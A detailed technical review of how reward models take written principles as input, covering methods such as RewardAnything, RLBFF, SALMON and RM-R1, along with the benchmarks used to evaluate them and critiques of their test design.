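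The human grades on familiar rubrics raised macro F1 from 0.353 to 0.431, although they contained nothing about the unfamiliar rubrics. They added more training data, and they may also have indicated which essays were good, since a pupil who handles counterarguments well probably draws sound conclusions too. If so, part of the gain does not come from using the rubric. The smaller gain from predicted grades could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

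Kumar and colleagues also tried an intermediate step, training the model to predict six general traits of an essay along with its grade. In the strictest setting, this raised macro F1 from 0.353 to 0.403. But training on the traits also makes the rubrics less unfamiliar. One trait, how far the essay considers and responds to other viewpoints, is very close to the rubric on counterarguments, so a model trained on it has some preparation for that rubric even without training on the rubric's grades.

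### Changing the dataset without stating a principle

Testing an ordinary reward model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on also tests it on preferences it did not learn. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. They mainly studied training strong models on labels from weaker ones, but they also trained comparison models on the datasets' original labels. The table shows the accuracy of those comparison models on the helpfulness datasets. All of them were built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

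| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

"Helpful" evidently does not refer to the same preference in every dataset. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, 11.6 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all six datasets and two model families, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.22 points. The average drop for helpfulness alone was 8.4 points, which implies a drop of only about 2 points for harmlessness.

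Le and colleagues also tested a penalty that keeps a reward model's internal representations close to those of the original language model. With this penalty, models trained on the weaker model's labels came within 5.45 points of a model trained on the target dataset. Nearly all of that gap came from the difference between the datasets, and only 0.23 points came from the weak labels.

We cannot tell from these results how much of the loss comes from a change in preference, because the datasets differ in other ways. The average preferred response is 56 tokens long in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. The prompts also differ, as do the labellers, who were people for those two datasets and GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and do not separate its causes. They call the transfer "zero-shot" because the models received no data from the new dataset, but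 the models received no written principle either. In tests of principle-following too, if the prompts and responses change along with the principle, a loss of several points may have little to do with the principle.

### Steering with examples

A user who cannot put a preference into words can supply example judgments instead. The examples can be included in the model's input or used to update some of its weights. Neither method is zero-shot as the term is used here, because a zero-shot model is given only the text of the principle.

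*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that takes as input up to 64 comparisons reflecting a shared preference. It then gives each new response a utility score u and a confidence score s. The probability that the first of two responses is better follows the Bradley–Terry form, μ = σ(u₁ − u₂). The two confidence scores combine into a number τ, and the model represents its uncertainty about the true probability as a Beta distribution with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. A larger τ makes this distribution narrower around μ.

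Training rewards the model for predicting the preferred response, but penalises beliefs that stray far from a uniform distribution. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Hong and colleagues prove that the best value of μ for a training comparison is

μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ at 0.1, this gives 92% for one example and 98.8% for eight. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training has no such limit and keeps pushing the probability towards 100%.

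To measure how precisely the examples steer the model, Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on a fraction r of them, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then recorded p(r), the share of new pairs on which the model chose according to the reversed preference. The calibration error is the average gap between the two:

error = average of |p(r) − r| over the 11 values of r

If 30% of the examples have reversed labels, a perfectly calibrated model follows the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. On pairs about moral dilemmas, the new model's error was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64. A model that ignores the examples would follow the reversed preference equally often however many labels were reversed, and its error would be at least 0.27, so the new model does respond to the labels.

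Low calibration error is desirable when a user's examples reflect mixed preferences, but not when some of the examples are mistakes. If three of a user's ten examples are mistakes, the user would want the model to follow the other seven every time. A model that always followed the majority would have an error of 0.18, which is worse than the new model's.

With examples that favoured more harmful or dishonest responses, the model matched as many as 89% of the reversed labels. Increasing the number of examples from one to 64 also raised its accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8%. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on the same preference data but from a different base model, scored 70.2% without any examples. So on standard preferences, the examples mostly brought the steerable model up to the level of an ordinary one.

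*Using Context Is Not Enough* reports less favourable results for examples in the input. It tested models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters that predict a user's choices from that user's past comparisons. The models did use these comparisons, which raised the smaller model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons from that dataset was only 53%. Reversing the labels on past comparisons changed only 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct. The paper suggests that the models relied on other cues, such as the subjects a user had asked about, instead of on which response the user chose.

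The paper's alternative is training at test time. For each past comparison, it changes a weight matrix W inside the model:

W ← W + η · v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction derived from the part of the model that produces the score, and η sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the change to the weights. With this method, swapping the labels changed 77.81% of the correct predictions. The method also raised accuracy on new comparisons from 53% to 75% on one dataset, and by 4 and 10 points on the other two for the same model.

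The 14% figure is compatible with the 89% that Hong and colleagues found. Their models were larger, at 3 and 4 billion parameters, and their examples reflected one preference that was easy to recognise. The two figures also measure different things. A model with 53% accuracy has inferred little about a user, so many of its correct predictions come from luck or default preferences, and new labels need not change them.

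Examples can convey a trade-off that is hard to state as a written principle, such as how much extra length one more useful fact justifies. But someone has to make the judgments, and the examples may fit more than one principle. If the kettle manufacturer picks the short answer in eight comparisons and the short answers are also the more confident ones, the comparisons don't show which quality mattered. Long examples also slow the model down. Test-time training avoids that slowdown when scoring new responses, and ran 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the examples in the input, but it needs access to the model's weights and a separate set of changes for each user. A written principle takes one sentence, which anyone can read and correct.

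### Building a harder split

Holding out a category of principles also requires removing related principles listed under other headings. In the RewardAnything pool, the principle about concise language belongs to style and the one about detailed responses belongs to content, so a model trained without the style category would still be trained to judge length. To make length a new kind of principle, a developer would have to remove every principle about length, detail or coverage. The RPR training set comes close by accident, because it excludes criteria about level of detail. For a model trained on it, a concise-versus-comprehensive test could count as a test of a new kind of principle, although other training data may still have taught the model a default preference about length.

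To test a new direction, the developer would train one model on principles that favour comprehensive answers and none that favour concise ones, a second on the reverse, and a third on both. The developer would then test all three on pairs where comprehensiveness and concision conflict. If the first two models match the third, they have learned to use the principle. If each keeps choosing the kind of answer its training favoured, they have learned a preference about length.

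The developer should also report how far each test principle is from the nearest training principle, and give accuracy separately for near and distant principles. To find out when annotators had made the same point in different words, Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn each principle into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the similarity between embeddings. After checking several thresholds by hand, they found that a similarity above 0.8 matched synonyms without requiring the same words. A developer could use the same method and threshold to count how many test principles only reword a training principle.

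Embedding similarity is a poor guide to whether two principles favour the same responses. "Prefer the concise answer" and "prefer the comprehensive answer" are opposites, but their embeddings may be close because they share most of their words and their subject. A better measure would be how often two principles favour different responses on the same pairs. That share should be near 0% for two wordings of one principle, about 50% for unrelated principles, and near 100% for opposites.

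The test should also vary the principle and the responses separately, as Kumar and colleagues partly did. Comparing scores for familiar and unfamiliar principles on the same new responses would show how much the change of principle lowers the scores. The number of principles affects how precise the average is. If accuracy varies from one principle to another with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is at least 1.4 points with 50 principles and at least 4.1 with six. Adding more responses per principle cannot reduce these minimums.

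## How reward models are built to take a principle as input

The simplest way to get a principle-following reward model is to write the principle into the prompt of a general-purpose language model and ask for a score. This takes no training. Yu and colleagues used one such prompt for all the generative models they tested on their benchmark, RABench. Given the principle, the user's question and the candidate responses, the model scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks the whole list. They instruct the model to prioritize the principle over "typical general preferences", but not to endorse harmful content.

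When a user supplies several criteria, the judge can score each one separately and add up the results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the total as

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

where c_k is a criterion, w_k is its weight and s is the score of response y on that criterion. In the system described in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge sees one criterion at a time and answers "yes", "part" or "no". Suppose these answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the kettle manufacturer gives a weight of 3 to the right temperature and 2 to brevity. The short Denver answer then earns 5 points and the long one 3. The separate verdicts also show the manufacturer where the long answer lost its points.

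Prompting a judge can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged responses by expert-written criteria, with an average of 7.44 per prompt. The judging cost about $12 for 50 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 32 prompts and 8 responses per prompt. That is 12,800 responses at just under a tenth of a cent each.

The quality of the scores depends on the judge. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of RABench's pairs correctly, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B ordered only 71.3% correctly. Developers train special reward models largely so that a small or fast model can judge about as well as a large one.

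### SALMON and its sampled principles

Sun and colleagues built SALMON's reward model in 2023 from synthetic comparisons. They took about 9,800 prompts from a public collection of conversations and had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write two responses to each. The same model then judged the responses, labelled A and B, under one principle at a time. For each principle, they calculated a preference score from the difference between the log probabilities of "A" and "B" as the model's next word. They averaged this score over both orderings of the responses, because language models tend to favour a position.

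To make a training example, they drew several principles at random and replaced some with negative versions. The principle with the largest preference score, in either direction, decided the label. Suppose the short Denver answer leads by 1.8 under one principle, and the long answer leads by 1.0 under each of two others. The short answer is labelled as preferred, although the long one leads slightly when the three scores are added. The model therefore learned to find the most decisive principle in a list, but not to weigh several principles against each other.

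The negative principles were meant to make the set more varied and to teach the model to understand prohibitions. They were not always opposites of the positive ones. For example, the negative version of the concision principle is that the answer should "circumvent directly addressing the task", not that it should be comprehensive. Both Denver answers address the task, so this principle does not distinguish between them.

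The reward model was a scalar model with the principles added to its input. Sun and colleagues first trained it on 320,000 ordinary comparisons from two public datasets, and then on the examples with principles, using the Bradley–Terry penalty. As Yu and colleagues point out, SALMON's developers released neither the reward model's weights nor its synthetic training data, so other researchers could not easily test it on their own principles.

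### RewardAnything

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything from Qwen3-8B. The model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses. The software first shuffles the responses and removes their authors' names. The model then writes its reasoning, a score from 1 to 5 for each response, and a ranking.

In one example from the paper, the principle is to tease gently, and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. Two playful replies that discourage theft get scores of 5 and 4. A serious refusal gets 1, and a cheerful set of instructions involving a knife and a screwdriver gets 2. The ranking, however, puts the serious refusal above the instructions. A developer who used the scores instead of the ranking would therefore reward the instructions more than the refusal.

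The training labels came from four larger models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each scored and ranked every list of responses. An algorithm then searched each model's ranking for the longest sequence of responses, not necessarily adjacent, whose order was supported by at least three models' scores, counting ties as support. It put the longest sequence it found at the top of the final ranking, added the remaining responses below, and copied all the scores from the model whose ranking it had used.

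This procedure can rank a response last just because the judges disagree about it. Suppose all four judges give responses A, B and C scores of 4, 3 and 2, but two judges give response D a 5 and the other two give it a 1. Only two judges support D's position wherever it is placed, so the procedure ranks it last. If the label takes its scores from a judge who liked D, it ranks D last but gives it the highest score. Nobody checked the training labels by hand, so contradictions like this could have remained in the data.

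The finished training set had about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, or about 43 pairs per list. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so a typical list must have had about ten responses.

Yu and colleagues trained the model on these lists with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The reward model now plays the role of the policy, and what it writes is an evaluation. It wrote 20 evaluations of each list, and each received a reward r_i for how well it matched the label. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group:

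A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes evaluations with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model. The labels contain scores and rankings but no reasoning, so the model can use any reasoning that leads to accurate scores.

The reward for an evaluation is

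r = 0.15 · format + 0.85 · accuracy

The format part checks that the evaluation contains reasoning, is valid JSON with the required fields, scores every response, and ranks the responses consistently with their scores. The accuracy part combines a penalty for reversed pairs, a comparison of the overall spread of scores, partial credit for scores close to the label's, and the agreement between the two rankings.

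The penalty for reversing a pair depends on how different the two responses are. Suppose the principle is "prefer the concise answer", and the label gives the short Denver answer a 5, the long one a 2, and an even longer one a 1. One evaluation swaps the top two scores and another swaps the bottom two, so each has one of the three pairs in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues describe the four parts of the accuracy reward in words, so the table uses simple versions of them with equal weights.

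| Part of the reward | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs, weighted by the gap in score | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spread of scores | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Closeness of scores | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Agreement of rankings | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy (average of the four) | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Total, with perfect format | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The score gaps within the three pairs of answers are 3, 4 and 1, which add up to 8. Swapping the top two answers reverses a gap of 3 and loses 3/8 of the first part, while swapping the bottom two loses only 1/8. The spread is perfect in both cases because the evaluations use the same three scores as the label. For closeness, each answer loses a quarter of a point for every point of error in its score. The last part averages Kendall's τ with a measure of whether the best answer comes first. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the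 share in the wrong order, is 1/3 for both evaluations. The best answer comes first only when the bottom two are swapped. If these were the only two evaluations in the group, GRPO would make the one that swaps the bottom two more likely and the other less likely.

### Yes-or-no principles from human comments

RLBFF uses annotators' comments on 40,821 pairs of responses, with up to three comments on each response. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 extract yes-or-no principles from these comments and quote the words that supported each one. For example, a complaint that some code lacked inline comments became "includes inline comments: no".

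Wang and colleagues filtered 1.2 million extracted principles down to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those on which annotators agreed. They dropped a principle if the quoted words did not closely match the comment, which removed 2.2% of the principles. They also dropped "helpfulness", because it describes overall quality, and every principle that a response satisfied only partially. By far the strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had made a similar point. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the extracted judgments, and their majority view agreed with 88.9% of them.

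The reward model learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a principle P, a prompt Q and a single response X. Its reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

R(P, Q, X) = log Pr(Yes | P, Q, X) − log Pr(No | P, Q, X)

If the model gives the short Denver answer a 95% chance of being concise and the long one a 30% chance, their rewards are 2.94 and −0.85. A probability of 50% gives a reward of 0. The formula magnifies differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41.

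The reward measures the probability the model assigns to a response satisfying the principle, which is not quite the same as how well the response satisfies it. A five-word answer and a 15-word answer may both be obviously concise. If the model gives each a 99% probability of being concise, they get the same reward, although a user who asked for the more concise answer would want the five-word one.

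Wang and colleagues built two versions. The scalar version, based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, answers immediately with a single token. The generative version, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons first and was trained with GRPO. For this version, the software returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and if either "Yes" or "No" was missing, Wang and colleagues set the reward to −50, both to discourage extreme confidence and to simplify the code. As a result, a response could get the worst possible reward because the model gave "Yes" such a high probability that "No" was not in the top 20.

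They also measured how the varied principles affected the scalar version's accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, another test that mainly concerns correctness. The table shows the results.

| Principles in training | Principle in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Many | "Accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9% | 70.9% |
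| Many | A different one for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Training on many principles helped on RM-Bench but not on JudgeBench, while choosing a principle for each category helped on both. But the meaning of the chosen principle may not explain the whole gain from choosing. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, Wang and colleagues used the principle "ethical compliance", which hardly describes what makes an answer correct. Accuracy on those questions was 74.5% with that principle, compared with 69.4% with "accuracy of information".

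### Learning from written reasoning

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained their model on written reasoning as well as verdicts. They sampled 20,000 examples from 45 public sources and used templates or GPT-4.1 mini to add rubrics where they were missing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then judged each example by its rubric and wrote out its reasoning. They kept about 14,000 examples where its verdict matched the original label. A smaller set of 4,000 also excluded easy examples, which a small model had judged correctly in all five attempts.

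R3 uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text token by token. The resulting models can score one response from 1 to 5, choose between two, or give a true-or-false verdict. The rubrics were written for examples that already had labels, so the training did not systematically show the same two responses with one rubric that favours the first and another that favours the second.

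### Models that write their own criteria

Criteria can come from users, another model or the reward model itself, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM are the best-known reward models that write their own criteria.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had their model first decide whether a prompt is a reasoning task or ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares the two responses with its solution. For chat, it writes a rubric with weights, justifies them, and judges the responses by the rubric. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models, then trained it using GRPO with a reward of 1 if the final verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise.

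Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM in a similar way. The model generates principles for each prompt and its responses, critiques the responses against those principles, and scores each response from 1 to 10. It can repeat this with new principles and add up the scores.

When a reward model writes its own principles, users don't have to supply them. A developer with thousands of different prompts could hardly write a good rubric for each, and a patient may not know what a good medical answer should contain. Writing principles also seems to make the model's verdicts more accurate. DeepSeek-GRM's average score on four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5 when it judged without writing principles first.

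A model may need training before the principles it writes improve its judgments. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. Its score rose to 77.8% when Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. That figure overstates the method's benefit because the filter used the correct answers, but it suggests that the choice of principles matters.

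The disadvantage is that users lose control. In one of RM-R1's evaluations, about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the rubric weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. A similar rubric for the Denver question would favour the long answer, whatever the kettle manufacturer wanted. The training encourages this because it rewards any rubric that leads to the verdict in an ordinary preference dataset. Yu and colleagues raise the same objection to models that choose their own principles.

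Wang and colleagues write that users cannot supply criteria to RM-R1, while Anugraha and colleagues list its rubrics as customizable. Both descriptions are partly right. Users can type a principle into the prompt of any generative model, but RM-R1's training never rewarded it for following one.

Some work from 2026 combines the two approaches. *AdaPRA*, for example, lets its judge revise the rubrics it receives. *CDRRM* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them. A user could in principle edit the rubric before it reaches the judge, although the judge learned from rubrics that the first model wrote.

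### Which parts of RewardAnything's training matter

Yu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method one at a time and measured the accuracy on RABench.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| No reward for format | 78.5% |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| No reasoning when used | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without reward training | 71.3% |
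| No principles in training or use | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Removing the principles lowered accuracy by 14.5 points, to 67.4%, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that explicit principles are critical. Some loss was inevitable because the labels depend on principles that this version was not given. The 67.4% is more useful as an estimate of the share of pairs a model can get right from default preferences alone. The experiment does not show how well a model trained without principles would do if given them at test time.

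The result for the version trained on pairs is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues considered it computationally infeasible to compare RABench's long lists pair by pair, so this version probably had to rank whole lists in the test. If so, its score was lower partly because the format was unfamiliar.

Supervised fine-tuning left the model 9 points worse than no reward training at all. Yu and colleagues suggest that it makes the model overfit and memorise, while GRPO helps it generalise. But their training examples contained only scores and rankings, so fine-tuning would have taught the model to give scores without reasoning first, and the full model lost 8 points when it could not reason. The comparison may therefore have changed both the training method and whether the model reasoned before scoring.

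R3 tests this alternative because it used supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning. On RM-Bench, fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, the same base model that Yu and colleagues had used, from 72.4% to 81.4%. Anugraha and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-14B with and without reasoning in the training examples. It scored 81.5% before fine-tuning, 83.5% after training with reasoning, and 71.2% after training without it. Fine-tuning also lowered the score when the examples lacked rubrics (76.3%) or were chosen at random (77.0%), so other aspects of data quality matter too. But leaving out the reasoning lowered it the most, which fits the alternative.

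For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 9,000 examples, once with only the verdicts and once with reasoning too. Reasoning helped again, with an average score on three benchmarks of 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for verdicts alone. But training on verdicts alone did not make the model worse on RewardBench, the one benchmark for which they also report the original model's score. It raised the score from 85.8% to 88.8%. One possible reason for the difference from Qwen3 is that Qwen3 models already reason at length before answering, so training that skips this step can harm them more.

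Missing reasoning is therefore a better-supported explanation for the 62.3% than memorisation, but it isn't proven. RM-Bench and RewardBench mostly test ordinary quality, not new principles, and GRPO may still generalise better. Settling the question would require fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on RewardAnything's lists with good written reasoning added, then testing it on RABench.

### The cost of scoring ten responses

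Generative models can be slow because they write text one token at a time, which takes much longer than reading their input. The table compares the work needed to score ten 200-token responses, with another 100 tokens for the principle and the prompt. It assumes a judge writes 500 tokens about each response or pair, or 1,000 tokens about a whole list.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
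|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, as in RLBFF | 10 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Pointwise with reasoning | 10 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Listwise with reasoning, as in RewardAnything | 1 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| Every pair with reasoning, as in RM-R1 | 45 | 22,500 | 22,500 |

Comparing every pair takes the most computation, though a developer who only wants the best of ten responses could find it with nine comparisons in a knockout tournament. Judging ten responses on seven criteria, one criterion at a time, takes 70 calls, but each call's output can be a single word.

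Wang and colleagues report that their scalar model takes less than 0.1 seconds per task, while the generative models take more than 10 seconds. The arithmetic a language model does is roughly proportional to its size times the number of tokens, so under the table's assumptions the 70-billion-parameter scalar model does about eight times as much arithmetic as the 8-billion-parameter RewardAnything. It still finishes sooner because it can do nearly all of that arithmetic in parallel. Training the scalar model took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 512 hours for the generative version of RLBFF.

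Repeating an evaluation brings diminishing returns. DeepSeek-GRM, which can score a whole list in one call, averaged 67.9% accuracy with one evaluation, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32.

RewardAnything's single pass has drawbacks too. Yu and colleagues limited the input to 2,048 tokens in training, which leaves about 200 tokens per response in a list of ten. Ten long answers would far exceed that limit. Judging responses together also lets their order affect the result. When Wang and colleagues ran RewardAnything on JudgeBench, it chose the right response 77.1% of the time when that response came first and 65.1% when it came second. A pointwise model avoids this problem because it scores each response separately.

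## Benchmarks that score agreement with a stated principle

Yu and colleagues found that RewardAnything judged almost as well as GPT-4.1 on their own benchmark. On a different benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that it did worse than an ordinary reward model that takes no principle. Zhou and Li (2026) found in *RMGAP* that an ordinary scalar model with 8 billion parameters matched generative models many times its size.

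In all three benchmarks, a test item contains a preference stated in words, two or more responses, and a label for the response that best satisfies the preference. The score is how often the reward model agrees with the label. Much of the disagreement between the benchmarks comes from how each team built its items, especially how well a model can score while ignoring the preference.

### Measures and chance levels

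The table shows what two kinds of useless judge would score on each measure. One guesses at random, and the other ranks the same responses in the same order whatever preference it receives. The last column assumes that each response is the right answer equally often.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Random guessing | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | The better of two responses wins | 50% | 50% |
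| Pairwise accuracy, both orders | The better response wins whether it comes first or second | 25% | 50% |
| Best-of-4 accuracy | The right response ranks first of four | 25% | 25% |
| Kendall's τ | Not a success rate; runs from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency over three paraphrases | Three wordings of one preference give the same ranking of four responses | 0.17% | 100% |

When there are no ties, Kendall's τ equals 2p − 1, where p is the pairwise accuracy, so 70% accuracy is a τ of 0.4.

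Four responses have 24 possible orders. Three random rankings agree only if the second and third both match the first, which has a 1 in 576 (24 × 24) chance of happening, or 0.17%. The fixed ranking scores 100% because it does not depend on the preference or its wording. High consistency is therefore evidence that a model follows the preference only if its accuracy is also high.

Best-of-4 accuracy is the more relevant measure for anyone who uses a reward model to pick one of several drafts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026), which tests general response quality, mostly uses this format, with one good response and three worse ones.

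Pairwise accuracy does not determine best-of-4 accuracy. Suppose a model prefers the right response in 70% of its comparisons with three rivals, an average of 2.1 out of 3 per item. It might get all three comparisons right on 70% of the items and none on the rest, for a best-of-4 accuracy of 70%. Or it might get exactly two right on 90% of the items and all three on the other 10%, for a best-of-4 accuracy of 10%. If the errors were independent, best-of-4 accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

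Errors are seldom independent, because all three comparisons involve the same right response. If the model scores that response too low, it may well lose to every rival. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to longer lists allows for this. If the right response has the same score gap d over each rival, then

P(right response ranks first) = e^d / (e^d + 3)

A pairwise accuracy of 70% means that e^d = 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, which predicts a best-of-4 accuracy of 44%. The best scalar model on RMGAP had a pairwise accuracy of 70% and a best-of-4 accuracy of 49%. The extra 5 points are probably because some items are much easier than others, which moves the result towards the all-or-nothing case.

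### RABench and its panel of judges

Yu and colleagues built RABench from their 50 test principles and the prompts of RewardBench, an older benchmark of general quality. They discarded RewardBench's responses and labels, and instructed ten language models from six families to write new responses that followed a given principle. The four models that labelled RewardAnything's training data then scored and ranked these responses, and the algorithm used for that data extracted a consensus.

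The finished benchmark has 1,002 ranked lists, about 20 for each principle. The lists are equivalent to 31,806 pairs, or about 32 per list, so a typical list has eight or nine responses.

Two people checked every list. They judged whether the consensus ranking reflected the principle, and Yu and colleagues kept only the lists that both accepted. The two gave the same verdict 89% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.57. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

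κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Solving for chance agreement gives 74%, about what would result if two people each accepted 85% of the lists. In that case, both would have accepted the same 79% or so of the lists, and the check would have removed about a fifth.

The check is useful but limited, because accepting a plausible ranking of eight responses is much easier than producing one, and the annotators never ranked the responses themselves. The labels are still the panel's opinions, excluding those that a person found clearly wrong.

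The table gives the main results in percent. The third column is the pairwise accuracy calculated from the reported τ, which should match the second column if there are no ties or missing answers.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy implied by τ | Safety prompts | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (on the panel) | 82.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 81.9 |
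| DeepSeek-V3 (on the panel) | 80.7 | 80.7 | 84.3 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (on the panel) | 72.8 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B (scalar) | 71.4 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 69.2 |
| GRM-Llama3.2, 3B (scalar) | 64.8 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, 8B (scalar) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 67.6 | 60.3 |

The benchmark also scores three of the four panel members, which have an advantage because each supplied a quarter of the votes that determined the labels. When the algorithm used GPT-4.1's ranking as its base, it also kept GPT-4.1's order for responses on which the panel disagreed. RewardAnything has an advantage too, since it learned from the same panel's labels.

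GPT-4.1's 82.5% is perhaps best read as a measure of how well one panel member agrees with the whole panel. An 8-billion-parameter model that reaches 81.9% has learned to predict the panel about as well as one of its members can. That is an achievement, and it makes the model a useful, cheaper substitute for four large models. These scores don't show whether people would rank the responses the same way.

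The two accuracy columns differ by 5 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yu and colleagues do not comment on these gaps, which could arise if unusable evaluations counted as errors for accuracy but not for τ. About 7% of Qwen3-8B's evaluations and 9% of Gemini's would have to be unusable. Some answers may have been cut off, because both models reason at length before answering and Yu and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens.

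This affects estimates of how much the reward training improved judgment. RewardAnything's accuracy is 10.6 points above that of Qwen3-8B, its base model, but measured by τ, the gain is only about 6 points. The rest may come from learning to finish in time and in the right format, which is useful but isn't better judgment.

### How much of RABench depends on the principle

FsfairX, an ordinary scalar reward model not trained to take principles, still ordered 71.4% of the pairs correctly. It came within 2 points of RewardAnything on safety prompts, but trailed it by 6 points on principles about tone and by 14 on principles about logic.

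It is not clear whether FsfairX received the principles. Yu and colleagues passed the principle to the other reward models as a system prompt in their RM-Bench experiment, but they do not say how they handled the scalar models on RABench. Some of FsfairX's 71.4% could come from using the principles if it received them; otherwise, all of it comes from default preferences.

Default preferences account for much of the score on this benchmark. RewardAnything scored 67.4% when trained and used without principles, and adding them gained a little under half of the remaining points.

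The reason is probably how Yu and colleagues collected the responses. All ten were written to follow the same principle, so they differ mainly in how well they follow it. The models that Yu and colleagues list range from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-4.1. A weak model is likely to follow the principle less well and to write a worse answer in other respects.

Suppose the principle is "prefer the concise answer" and ten models answer the Denver question. All ten would try to be brief, and the weakest might get the temperature wrong. Even a reward model that had never seen the principle would put that answer near the bottom. It would have much more trouble ranking a list in which half the models had aimed for concise answers and half for comprehensive ones, but RABench excludes such lists by design.

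### PrincipleBench and its human labels

Wang and colleagues used human labels instead. Annotators for an NVIDIA preference dataset, HelpSteer3, had recorded whether each response had defects such as repetition or incorrect information. Wang and colleagues obtained the unpublished records for the validation set and reworded the defects as seven principles. They kept a label only if all three annotators agreed, and a pair only if exactly one response satisfied the principle.

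The remaining 487 items cover general chat, science, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 natural languages. Some include up to ten earlier turns. To get an item right, a generative model that compares two responses has to choose the right one in both orders of presentation, while a pointwise model only has to give it the higher score.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five models, including the scalar and generative versions of the RLBFF model. The Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary scalar model that receives no principle. Wang and colleagues trained it on similar data, with the same prompts and responses. The item counts are calculated from the percentages.

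| Principle | Items | Bradley–Terry, no principle | RLBFF, scalar | RLBFF, generative | RewardAnything | R3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to prompt requirements | 150 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 65.3 |
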